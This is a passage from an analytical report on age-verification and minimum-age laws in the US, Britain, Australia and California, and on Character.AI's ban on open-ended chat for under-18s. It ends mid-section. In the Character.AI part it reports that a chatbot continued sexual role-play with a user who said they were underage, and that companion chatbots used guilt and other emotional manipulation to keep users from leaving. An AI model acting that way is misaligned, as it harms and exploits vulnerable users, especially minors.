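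The rise at XVideos did not make up for the fall at Pornhub, which had started with about three times as many searches. By these estimates, 300 searches for Pornhub and 100 for XVideos would become 147 and 148, and the total would fall by about a quarter, from 400 to 295. However, the two companies had only about 40 percent of the market, so some of the missing searches may have moved to other sites.

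The results hardly depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. They ran it 800 ways for each search term, and searches rose in 98.6 percent of the runs for XVideos and 80.9 percent of those for VPNs. All the exceptions measured the effect from the day a law passed instead of the day it took effect. The published version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), reports the same main estimates.

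Because Pornhub had blocked most of these states, the study largely measures what happens when a site leaves. Louisiana, where Pornhub stayed and checked ages, offers a rough comparison. Searches for Pornhub fell by about 35 points on Google's scale in Louisiana and 34 points across all the states. But searches for VPNs rose by only 3 to 5 points in Louisiana, compared with 13 overall. This might mean that a complete block leads more people to look for a way around it, though one state is weak evidence.

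The study's most serious limitation is that search data do not include the searcher's age. A 15-year-old who gave up looking for pornography and a 40-year-old who disliked showing a driving licence would both reduce searches for Pornhub. The figures therefore show that the public moved to sites without checks, but not whether minors did. Searches are also only an indirect measure of visits. Google searches for the two sites closely tracked estimates of their worldwide traffic, but people can also open a site directly.

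A federal judge temporarily blocked the part of Utah's 2026 law aimed at companies that let residents avoid age verification, according to KSL's *Judge temporarily blocks Utah's new age verification law in Pornhub lawsuit*.

### Age checks in Britain

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires pornography services to use "highly effective" age assurance, such as a face scan or a credit card check. The duty has covered sites that publish their own pornography since January 2025 and sites that host users' uploads since 25 July 2025. One national regulator, Ofcom, enforces it.

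Far more sites have complied in Britain than the American experience might suggest. By July 2026, all of the ten most popular pornography sites there and most of the top 100 had age checks, according to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026). Visits to pornography sites fell by about a third after the July deadline (Digital Watch's *Pornhub to block new UK users over tougher age-check rules*). Visits dropped sharply at many sites that introduced checks, while some sites without them became more popular.

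Ofcom found that the direct cost of checking ages was not prohibitive. Many sites lost more from the drop in traffic, especially if they depended on showing advertisements to large numbers of people. A site that complies therefore has a strong interest in enforcement against its competitors. Ofcom (2026) fined one provider £700,000 in September 2026 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring a request for information, and the site introduced checks. But Ofcom estimates that people in Britain visit about 20,000 pornography services, too many to investigate one at a time.

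Estimates of how many people avoid age checks vary with the group researchers ask. In an Ofcom survey, 25 percent of children aged 11 to 17 said they had used a VPN in the previous six months, but only 5 percent of children said they had bypassed an age check, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms*. VPNs have other uses, and some children may not admit to bypassing a check. Nearly half of adults who use pornography had visited sites without checks since the rules began, according to research reported by Newswav.

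### Pornhub's partial withdrawal from Britain

Aylo complied with Britain's age-verification law for six months, then blocked new users from 2 February 2026. People who had already verified their age kept access through their accounts. Aylo's executives said the law had failed to protect minors and had made the internet more dangerous. Alex Kekesi, a vice president, complained that "thousands of irresponsible porn sites will still be easy to access", according to DIGIT.

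In May 2026 Aylo reopened its sites to people using up-to-date iPhones and iPads, after Apple began asking British users to confirm that they were adults. Aylo had lobbied for this arrangement, in which Apple carries out the check. People with Android phones or Windows computers remained blocked unless they had verified earlier. 404 Media's *UK iPhone and iPad Users Can Watch Porn Again* reported that Aylo had never before returned to a market it had restricted over age-verification laws. On 23 September Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether Aylo had met its duty to keep children away from pornography.

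Aylo thus withdrew to gain negotiating leverage as well as to avoid cost. Its blocks in American states have lasted longer, some for more than three years, but the company could lift them just as easily if legislators moved age checks from sites to devices.

### Which pornography sites British children visited

Ofcom has better evidence about children than the search study could provide. Its *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026) tracked the phones, tablets and computers of 701 children aged 8 to 14 between October 2025 and March 2026. In a 28-day period, 54 children (8 percent) visited at least one pornography service. About half of those 54 visited only services with age checks.

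Most visits were too short for a child to have seen much. Almost two-thirds lasted less than ten seconds, and a visit could be just an age-check page. Many children moved quickly from site to site, possibly looking for one that would let them in. Of the 257 services the children visited, 118 had age checks, 18 blocked British users and 121 were open. Twenty-six children spent a total of six and a half hours on the open sites, not counting one child whose viewing was so heavy that Ofcom analysed it separately.

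The clearest example of substitution is a 14-year-old boy who also took part in an earlier round of the study, before Pornhub introduced age checks. In that round he visited only Pornhub, for 26 minutes in a month. In the later round he visited 25 services for a total of an hour, including 25 minutes on one site without checks. This fits Aylo's warning, but he was also older by then and might have watched more anyway.

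These findings suggest that age checks stop some younger children and send others to sites without checks. They cannot show which effect is larger, because Ofcom changed its methods between the two rounds and does not compare the totals. The study also leaves out 15- to 17-year-olds, who are probably more determined. On Apple devices, turning on a personal VPN switched off the tracker, so the study may have missed some children who got around the checks.

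Children often found sites without age checks through search engines, where about 30 percent of visits to pornography services began. Google and Bing have agreed to explore ways of making these sites harder to find, according to Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026). This could reduce switching to these sites without Ofcom having to act against every foreign website.

### Bluesky's block of Mississippi

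Age-verification laws have also led services that are not mainly pornographic to withdraw. In August 2025 Bluesky, a social network with a small staff, blocked everyone in Mississippi. A state law required social networks to verify the age of all users and get a parent's consent for those under 18, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Supreme Court had just let the state keep enforcing the law during a legal challenge, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

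Bluesky said it lacked the resources to build systems for checking ages and recording parents' consent. It also objected to collecting sensitive information from every user and tracking which users were children. The company presented the block as temporary, to last until the courts resolved the challenge. Adults willing to prove their age lost the service too. Some people outside Mississippi also lost access because their mobile networks made them appear to be in the state.

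Bluesky, a small company, stayed in some places with age-check laws. In Britain it asked users to prove their age only if they wanted adult content or private messages, and left the rest of the network open to everyone. It took a similar approach in South Dakota and Wyoming, whose pornography laws can cover a general social network because they set no minimum share of adult content. It withdrew where it had to check every user before granting access, rather than just restrict particular features. This suggests that the scope of a check can matter as much as its cost.

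### Small British websites

Several small British websites announced that they would close shortly before the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content took effect on 17 March 2025. The main age-check deadline came four months later, so the closures are evidence about the whole act and not only its protections for children.

Dee Kitchen, who ran a London cycling forum and hosted about 300 other small communities, announced in December 2024 that all of them would close the following March. Kitchen cited the cost of compliance and the risk of personal liability. But the cycling forum was still online after the planned date, so counting such announcements as closures would exaggerate the effect of the law.

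Other closures went ahead. Kevan Davis shut *Urban Dead*, a zombie browser game he had run since 2005, saying that even a one-person project could face heavy fines. The game closed for players everywhere, including adults in countries with no such law.

Ofcom replied that the duties are proportionate to a service's size and risk, and that it did not intend to penalise small, low-risk services that were trying in good faith to comply. The reply is partly right, since the maximum fine of £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, was never a realistic penalty for a hobby forum. But a volunteer must still assess the risks, keep records and judge whether the result is good enough. Even a modest burden can be enough to make a site that earns no money close, which hurts its users most.

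Withdrawing from a country does not end a site's liability for past conduct there. The image-hosting site Imgur blocked British users in September 2025, while the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) was investigating how Imgur's parent company handled children's data. The ICO called the withdrawal a commercial decision and said the company would remain responsible for any earlier breach of data protection law.

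## Minimum ages for social media in Australia and California

Age-verification laws for pornography keep minors away from material that states may lawfully deny them. Australia went further and ordered ordinary social networks, which most of its teenagers already used, to stop under-16s from holding accounts. California considered a similar rule in 2026 but instead let companies choose between barring under-16s and removing certain features for them.

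### What the Australian law requires

Australia's *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act 2024* added a minimum age for social media accounts to the country's online safety law. Since 10 December 2025, platforms have had to take "reasonable steps" to prevent Australians under 16 from having accounts. Unlike under COPPA, parents cannot consent to an exception. Neither parents nor children face penalties if an account stays open.

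The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, believes the law covers Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) explains that the regulator cannot formally declare a service covered, so each company must judge for itself. Several other companies, including Bluesky and the dating company Match, have told eSafety that the law applies to them. The communications minister exempted services used mainly for messaging, calls, online games, education, health or professional networking, so a 14-year-old who loses an Instagram account can still use WhatsApp.

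In March 2026 the minister tied the definition more closely to addictive or otherwise harmful design features. eSafety found that all ten platforms still met it, but in principle a platform might now be able to keep its users under 16 by removing those features. California later offered platforms a similar choice.

To show that a platform broke the law, eSafety must prove that the platform's systems were inadequate, not just that some children still have accounts. A court would consider what steps were available, how well they worked and what they cost. A platform cannot rely only on the age that users type in. eSafety recommends a series of checks, so that a user who passes a face scan but still seems to be under 16 would face a stricter check, such as one using bank records or an identity document.

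The maximum penalty was originally A$49.5 million. The government proposed doubling it to A$99 million for systematic breaches, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. By October 2026 the maximum was A$109.2 million (about US$76 million), according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *违反未成年社交媒体禁令，澳大利亚将起诉脸书等五大平台* (2026). The increase beyond A$99 million probably reflects a rise in the value of the "penalty units" that Australian law uses to set fines.

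### How many accounts the platforms removed

Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December 2025, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*. By early March they had blocked about 310,000 more. eSafety's figures came from the companies, which were legally required to answer its questions. The figures count accounts rather than children, and one child may have had accounts on several platforms. Some of the accounts were inactive.

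Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported removing more than 500,000 accounts in the lead-up to the law and more than 750,000 in total by 30 June (Meta, 2026). In early December 2026 the company put its first-year total at 1,536,000, according to *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (The Straits Times, 2026). Meta thus removed about 250,000 accounts in the first half of 2026 and roughly three times as many in the following five months.

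Meta attributes its progress to easier reporting, better detection of people who sign up again, and AI that looks for clues such as birthday posts and mentions of school grades. The acceleration also coincided with the higher penalty and the threat of court action. Many of the accounts removed after June were probably open when the researchers surveyed children, so the surveys may understate what the law has achieved since.

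### How many children stayed

| Survey | Participants | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety, January–February 2026 | 898 parents of children aged 8–15 | Child has an account | 49.7% | 31.3% |
| eSafety, March–April 2026 | 803 children aged 10–15 | Has an account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| eSafety, March–April 2026 | The same 803 children | Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |

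The children's survey is the better evidence. For *Early days, early insights* (2026), the regulator, eSafety, questioned the same children shortly before or around the time the law took effect and again about three months later. Stanford University's Social Media Lab advised on the design and reviewed the report. About seven in ten of the children who had an account at the first survey still had one at the second. Five percent of all the children had no account at the first survey but had one by the second.

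Parents reported a much larger fall. The two surveys covered different ages and asked different questions, but parents also seem to have known less than before about their children's social media use. Among parents whose children said they had used social media in the past four weeks, the share who were unaware of it rose from 23 to 33 percent. The increase appeared only among parents of girls and of children aged 10 to 12. Some families may have assumed that the law was keeping their children off social media.

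Independent research by a University of Newcastle team, published in the *British Medical Journal*, found similar results. The team followed 408 Australians aged 12 to 17. After three months, more than 85 percent of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Daily use was stable among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose among those over 16, whom the law does not cover. Between 15 and 19 percent of participants reported using a fake account, and between 9 and 29 percent reported using someone else's.

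Both studies rely on young people's own reports. Children may hide accounts they know they should not have, so even these figures could be too low.

### Why age checks let them through

In eSafety's survey, half of the children who kept accounts (50.2 percent) said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Children could give more than one reason, and 37.1 percent said their account listed them as 16 or older. Smaller shares said that an age check had got their age wrong (18.2 percent), that a parent had helped them (10.9 percent), or that they had used a VPN (7.4 percent).

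Better technology would have made little difference to many of these accounts, because the platforms had not used the technology they already had. In March, eSafety reported that some platforms had age-inference software but did not use it to enforce the minimum age, while others took months to flag a child. Some blocked a rejected child for only a few hours before the child could try again with an earlier birth year. One platform asked a mother for a lawyer's letter to prove she was the parent of the child she was reporting.

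When platforms checked ages, they often used face scans. The government's Age Assurance Technology Trial, which tested commercial products before the law began, found that face scans worked well for people much older or younger than 16 but made more errors near that age. At least one platform still invited users who had said they were under 16 to take an age check in case they had entered the wrong age. A 14-year-old could pass a face scan and keep the account.

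Allowing repeated attempts makes these errors much more serious. Suppose a face scan is right on average but its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. (This figure is invented, not a result of the trial.) If the errors on each attempt are independent, the chance of being judged 16 or older at least once is:

| True age | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 24 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
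| 13 | 2% | 11% | 42% |
| 14 | 9% | 38% | 90% |
| 15 | 25% | 77% | Over 99% |

The table exaggerates the effect of repeated attempts because real attempts are not independent, as the same face tends to produce the same error. But a child can make attempts less alike by changing the lighting, her expression or her make-up. eSafety says good practice is to allow no more than five attempts. According to FBC News, its commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said one platform had allowed users an average of 24 a day before reversing the practice.

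A platform could reduce these errors by requiring an estimated age of 18. With the same hypothetical scanner, only about 2 percent of 15-year-olds would pass on the first attempt, but three-quarters of 17-year-olds would fail and have to prove their age another way, even though the law allows them an account. So far eSafety has not found that platforms widely block people who are old enough.

### Watching without an account

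The Australian law restricts children's accounts but not their viewing, so a child can still open YouTube in a browser or watch it on a family television through a parent's account. Between eSafety's first and second surveys, the share of children with their own YouTube account fell from 33 to 23 percent. The share who used YouTube fell only from 78 to 74 percent, which was not a statistically significant change. In the second survey, about half of all the children were using YouTube without their own account.

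Snapchat was the only platform whose use fell significantly, from 31.5 to 27.9 percent. It is mainly for messaging friends, so a child who loses her account loses most of the service. A ban on accounts is likely to keep children off a service like Snapchat more effectively than off one where they can watch videos without an account.

Removing an account also removes the protections attached to it. On a supervised YouTube account, a parent can choose which kinds of videos a child sees and block particular channels, and YouTube can remind a teenager to take a break or go to bed. Before the law took effect, YouTube objected that signed-out children would lose these protections and be less safe. The company had an interest in keeping its users, but it accurately described the protections they would lose.

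A signed-out child avoids other risks, because she cannot post, comment or receive messages from strangers, and the platform has less of her history to use in choosing videos that keep her watching. YouTube also doesn't show age-restricted videos to anyone who is signed out. One child told eSafety that they could now "only view as a guest, which is limited". The change was probably worse for a 10-year-old whose parents had set up a supervised account, but it may have helped a 14-year-old whom strangers had been messaging.

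Children who keep an account under a false age can be less protected than they would be under their real age. Instagram's accounts for teenagers are private by default and limit who can message them. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen these settings, but 16- and 17-year-olds don't. A 14-year-old who says she is 16 can therefore loosen them on her own.

In September 2026 the Australian Government published a draft of its *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026*, which would add a duty on providers' conduct to the minimum age. Such a duty could protect children who still watch without an account, whom the minimum age does not help.

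### Other services and wellbeing

Some children may have moved to other services. The share of surveyed children using Pinterest, which eSafety does not treat as restricted, rose from 16.6 to 21.8 percent, and the share using BeReal, a photo-sharing app, rose from 0.2 to 2.2 percent. Use of Reddit, which is restricted, also rose, from 6.1 to 9.4 percent. The share using messaging services at least daily grew from 40.5 to 52.3 percent, and daily online gaming increased slightly. Use of AI chatbots did not change significantly.

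These figures do not prove that the law caused substitution. The survey had no comparison group of children outside Australia. Its first round took place at the end of a school year and its second near the start of the next. Children also tend to message more as they get older. Downloads of several lesser-known apps spiked around 10 December, but eSafety (2026) found that use had not necessarily grown to match.

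The children reported little or no change in their wellbeing, offline activities or problematic internet use. Almost two-thirds said the law had not affected them. A few found it harder to stay in touch with friends, and a few felt safer or under less pressure to be online. The share who thought that children without social media were missing out fell from 43 to 36 percent, which matters because many parents give in when their child's peers have accounts. eSafety received about as many complaints of cyberbullying and image-based abuse involving under-16s with accounts in January and February 2026 as a year earlier.

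More than four-fifths of the children were still using the platforms, so the survey mostly measured the wellbeing of children whom the ban had not kept away. It therefore does not show that keeping children off social media has no effect on them. eSafety said it was too early to judge whether the law had achieved its aims, and plans further surveys until late 2027.

### Enforcement and the value of a weak ban

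In March 2026 eSafety announced investigations into Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and aimed to decide on at least some of them by mid-year. In October the communications minister, Anika Wells, said she expected legal action against all five. The regulator was still gathering evidence, using new powers to demand documents and question current and former employees. Meta also faced a class action over alleged harm to children (de Guzman, *Meta Sued in Australia Over Alleged Harm to Children*, 2026).

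Australia's social media ban for children is being challenged in the country's highest court. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) reported on the hearings in November. Government lawyers argued there that the ban was necessary to protect developing brains, according to Associated Press' *Australia argues in court that social media ban is needed* (2026).

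A platform under this law cannot lawfully keep under-16s' accounts, so its financial choice is whether to exclude them effectively or only in name. Suppose, using invented revenue figures, that it earns A$50 million a year from under-16s and would keep 70 percent of that with weak checks but only 10 percent with strong ones. Strong checks would cost it A$30 million a year more than weak ones. If it expects at most one fine, at the original maximum of A$49.5 million, weak checks are more profitable unless the chance of paying the fine is above about 61 percent. With a maximum of A$109.2 million, that threshold falls to about 27 percent. A company would also consider its reputation, but the example shows why doubling the penalty could matter even before any company has paid it.

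### California's AB 1709

California's bill began as a ban. The version of 23 April 2026 would have prohibited platforms with "addictive feeds" from letting under-16s create or keep accounts, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1709* (2026). An earlier analysis for the state Assembly described Australia's law as the first of its kind. The civil liberties group ACLU California Action, LGBT organisations and technology industry groups opposed the ban.

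Lawmakers then changed the bill to regulate features instead. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that had pressed for the change, praised the final version for preserving young people's access. The Senate passed it by 39 votes to 0 on 31 August, and Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September, the same day he signed the state's companion chatbot law. The social media law takes effect in January 2027.

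According to CalMatters, the final law requires platforms either to stop offering "addictive" tools such as infinite scroll and autoplay to users under 16 or to keep those users off entirely. Infinite scroll keeps adding posts so that a feed never ends, and autoplay starts the next video automatically. The law also creates a commission to advise on how to carry it out.

Supporters argue that these tools are designed to override a child's intention to stop, and that parents cannot be expected to compete with them. Common Sense Media (2026), a charity that co-sponsored the bill, said lawsuits had revealed companies' own research showing that such designs hooked children. In supporters' view, the law removes only the harmful part of the product, because a child can still talk to friends and follow the news without these tools.

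The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the bill amounted to a ban. This was plainly true of the spring version. Whether it is true of the final law depends on what platforms do, because teenagers lose access if a platform chooses to exclude them, even though the law allows another option. Either option may also mean age checks for adults, unless the platform removes the features for everyone.

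### Which option a platform would choose

In the earlier decision model, R was the revenue from minors, k the share of it from those who pass as older, and C the cost of the safer version. Here the platform keeps the share k whichever option it chooses. Let f be the proportion of the remaining revenue that survives without the features. If the age checks and the legal risks are the same under both options, redesign pays better when

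f(1 − k)R > C

Suppose R is 10 and C is 2. With strict age checks (k = 0.1), the platform should redesign if the restricted version keeps at least about 22 percent of the revenue. With weak checks (k = 0.7), the restricted version would need to keep about 67 percent. When most children can get the ordinary version by lying about their age, few are left to use the restricted one, so it may not be worth building.

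By this reasoning, most large platforms would probably keep their users under 16. Few would lose four-fifths of that revenue by making users press a button to see more posts, though services built around an endless stream of videos, such as TikTok, have more to lose than those people use mainly to talk to friends. As under the state's chatbot law, small networks have more reason than large ones to exclude under-16s.

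According to KALW's *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for kids* (2026), a week before AB 1709 passed, Meta agreed to make changes similar to those in the bill and to pay $18 billion to settle claims by US states that features of its products harm children. Because Meta has to build the restricted version anyway, it would save little by excluding Californian teenagers.

Like the pornography company Aylo, Meta would prefer phones and app stores to establish users' ages. In November 2026, Meta began using an age range that Apple can supply for Australian users if a parent has allowed it. The signal had been available for months. In March, eSafety had criticised platforms, without naming them, for not using such signals. Some of those platforms had campaigned for years for app stores to check ages.

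## Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s

In November 2025, Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat, the main feature of its companion chatbots, after trying for about a year to make it safer for them. Australia and California passed laws on how social networks must treat under-16s, but no statute required Character.AI's ban.

Character.AI's users chat with characters that other users created, such as film heroes, therapists and romantic partners. The company calls this open-ended chat because the conversations have no fixed subject or end. The service opened in 2022 and grew to more than 20 million users and 10 million characters, according to The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026). Michael Robb of Common Sense Media describes it as the most popular companion platform among teenagers.

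SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that minors made up about 10 percent of Character.AI's 20 million users, or about 2 million people. According to TechYes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*, that share was based on the ages users gave, and the real number was unknown.

### The first lawsuit and the redesign

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida. He had died by suicide that year after becoming romantically and sexually involved with one of the company's characters. Garcia accused the company of abusing him sexually and emotionally. Several other families later sued too.

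On the day Garcia sued, the company introduced changes meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. It later gave minors a separate AI model and added notices reminding users that the characters were not real people. Dataconomy (2025) also lists a filtered selection of characters and a tool for parents to monitor their children's use.

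Futurism, a technology news site, tested the filter with accounts registered to users aged 14, 16 and 17. These accounts could not open characters from *The Hunger Games* or based on celebrities, but an adult account could. A teenager could therefore avoid the safer version by entering an earlier birth year.

The number of under-18 users fell noticeably after Character.AI introduced the safety measures, according to Dataconomy. Some teenagers may have lost interest in a more restricted product, while others may have signed up again claiming to be adults. Either way, the company had fewer known minors to lose by the time it considered a ban.

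### The ban of November 2025

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then they could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit that would shrink over the following weeks. Fortune (2025) reported that the company was building a replacement in which teenagers could make videos, stories and streams with the characters. One of the replacement formats, Stories, is a kind of guided interactive fiction in which teenagers could still steer a character through a plot but could not chat freely with it about their own lives.

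The change was therefore partly a redesign. Teenagers who used the service for fiction kept some of what they wanted, but those looking for a companion lost nearly all of it.

### Why the company acted

The company was under legal and political pressure. Families were suing it for damages, and the FTC had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. The day before the announcement, two US senators introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to bar minors from using AI companions.

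In its public statement, the company cited news reports and questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Futurism pointed out that the statement did not mention the lawsuits. According to CCStartup, Karandeep Anand, then chief executive, called the ban the right thing to do because the long-term effects on teenagers were unknown. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) thought the timing suggested that lawyers were involved.

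These explanations are compatible. If long conversations can harm a teenager even when every filter works, better filters will not end the company's liability. In the earlier model, the expected penalties after a redesign (pL) would stay high. But Garcia's lawsuit alone does not explain the ban, because the company responded to it with a redesign and let minors keep chatting for another year. During that year, more families sued, regulators began asking questions, and legislation became more likely. The public evidence does not show which of these mattered most.

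The company also stood to lose little money from the ban. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures that 404 Media took from a later court declaration. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, but its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. If minors accounted for a tenth of both, they brought in at most $530,000 a month and cost about $1 million in computing, before any spending on their protection or on lawyers. Teenagers may have chatted more than adults and paid less, which would widen the gap. Excluding them did mean giving up users who might have become profitable later.

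### How the company checked ages

The company introduced new age checks along with the ban. Its own software estimates a user's age from the kinds of characters the user chooses and from other data from the site and third parties. The company said it would use this software on both new and existing users. It also uses outside tools such as Persona, an identity-checking service, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*.

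This is a more serious check than the typed birth date the service previously relied on, which Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, described as easy to fake. But nobody appears to have published a test of how many minors the new system catches. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), an academic study of young people's use of Character.AI, describes the company's enforcement as weak and reports that young people still gained access. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal, and some of it may predate the ban.

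Campaigners raised the same problem when the company announced the ban. Garcia considered an age check meaningless without transparency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). The advocacy group ParentsTogether called the ban an important recognition of the risks but said it was unclear how the company would enforce it. Australia's eSafety could require social networks to report how many accounts they had removed, but no comparable figures are available for Character.AI.

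The quality of age checks matters more after a ban than before it. Under the redesign, a 15-year-old who gave her real age could still chat, with filters and parental reports. Since the ban, she can chat only by passing as an adult, without those protections.

### How teenagers reacted

Some teenagers were deeply upset. Olga Lopez, who was 13, said "I'm losing the memories I had with these bots", according to WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships*. Another teenager wrote on Reddit about crying for days. The company apologised to its teenage users and said it had not taken the step lightly, though Anand said "This wasn't a very hard decision".

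*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence. The researchers collected 895,600 Reddit posts from communities about AI chatbots, filtered them by keyword, and used a language model to identify those probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds. In a test on 1,000 posts, the model was right about 95 percent of the posts it attributed to teenagers, but it missed about a quarter of the teenagers' posts. The researchers then analysed quotations from 3,930 posts about several chatbots, including Character.AI.

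One user who had relied on an app to manage their mental health lost access because they were a minor. Others wanted platforms to block sexual material and set sensible limits without removing the emotional and creative uses. Another user stopped using a platform that had asked for a face check because they feared hackers and the loss of anonymity. Other posts support the case for excluding minors. In one, a user told a chatbot that they were underage, and it continued the role-play with sexual language and unwanted physical contact.

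The study cannot show how common these reactions were. Its search terms favoured posts about attachment, distress and overuse, so teenagers who were not upset by the ban and did something else are unlikely to appear in it. It also did not compare the same teenagers before and after the ban.

Traffic figures do not establish how many minors left the service. The website had about 184 million visits a month around the time of the ban, according to Jones's *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*. *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reported that a group of state attorneys general still put the service's monthly users at more than 20 million in October 2026. Few minors may have left, new adults may have replaced those who did, or the attorneys general may have used an old figure.

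### Where excluded teenagers went

After the ban, many teenagers asked on Reddit for alternatives, and small developers went there to recruit them. For *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026), the Bureau of Investigative Journalism interviewed four developers of such apps. Dennis Colley, who launched HereHaven in January 2026, said of the people leaving Character.AI, "I'm totally trying to capitalise on it." He described his core users as roughly 16 to 25.

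Some of the alternatives were clearly more dangerous than the service the teenagers had lost. The Bureau reviewed dozens of companion and role-play platforms and found some that attracted young users with characters built around incest, coercion and self-harm. Many only required users to tick a box to confirm their age. The developer of Seewa AI could read users' conversations, although his site described them as encrypted. Another developer said stronger age checks would only drive users away.

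This is good evidence that substitution happened, but it does not show how much. The developers were describing their own success, and some collected no data on age. Seewa AI had fewer than 400 users. OpenCharacter, whose founder said users came from Character.AI communities "almost immediately", reached 100,000. Even if all of them had been minors excluded from Character.AI, they would have been only 5 percent of the 2 million. The others may have gone to larger companion services or general-purpose chatbots, stayed on Character.AI under a false age, or stopped using companions. No study appears to have followed a group of these minors to find out.

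### Praise for the ban and fears about it

Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for some of the families, praised the ban. Common Sense Media had already advised that no one under 18 use Character.AI. It acknowledged that role-play and story writing could stimulate the imagination, but argued that adolescents are more easily harmed by these products because they are more impulsive and more likely to test boundaries. By that reasoning the ban was late, since the company let minors use open-ended chat for a year after Garcia sued.

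The way companion apps respond to users who try to leave gives this view some support. The Bureau describes research by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, who analysed 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps, including Character.AI. About 37 percent of the chatbots' replies used emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty. A company can redesign its chatbot to remove that behaviour, but users will then probably spend less time with it.

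In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that some young people might harm themselves when they suddenly lost their chatbots, and asked the state to issue a public warning. The professor's warning was mainly an argument for withdrawing the chatbots more slowly and with better support. The company replied that it had consulted experts, reduced chat time gradually and offered lists of mental health resources and other forums for teenagers. The phase-out took 27 days. There seem to be no published figures on self-harm among the excluded users, so it is unknown whether the professor's fear came true.

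*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* argues that the ban also stopped the playful, creative and emotionally expressive things that young people did with the characters.

Some people who did not oppose the ban are also concerned about migration. Meetali Jain, whose organisation represented Garcia, told the Bureau that the small competitors' rush for Character.AI's former users was "a race to the bottom". Someone can believe Character.AI was right to exclude minors and still think minors will be safer only if its competitors have to do the same.

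### Settlement, bankruptcy and the sale of users' chats

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had close financial ties to the company, agreed to settle lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental health crises, according to a headline in The American Bazaar. They did not disclose the amount. The cases never reached a verdict, so other chatbot companies did not learn whether a court would have held Character.AI liable or counted its redesign in its favour.

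On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US procedure that lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. In its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". If nobody made a suitable offer, the company would close the platform, a market exit that would have affected adults too.

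The ban was probably not a major cause of the company's bankruptcy. The company said in court filings that legal costs had contributed but that the business was unsustainable even without them (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). By August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Even if minors had provided 30 percent of its revenue at the peak, losing them would have cost about $1.6 million a month, and the company would have saved the cost of running their chats. However, the ban may have hurt the company in ways these figures don't include, such as by making it less attractive to investors who wanted growth.

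The ban ended open-ended chats with teenagers, but the company still had their old conversations, which became an asset it could sell in bankruptcy. The attorneys general counted about 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million that belonged to minors. In November a newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, offered $10 million for the app and its data. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the proposed deal placed no privacy limits on the buyer.

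The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed selling users' data on those terms. The judge allowed the bid to open the auction only if Character.AI revealed who was behind it. It was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The sale still needs the court's approval. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says it will not transfer the accounts and data of under-18s. This may not protect minors who registered as adults, since the company might not recognise their accounts as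 children's.

The ban was a company policy, so a new owner could lift it wherever the law allows. Colin Adams, the chief executive who took Character.AI into bankruptcy, said the buyer was committed to upholding the platform's safety standards.

### Meta's pause

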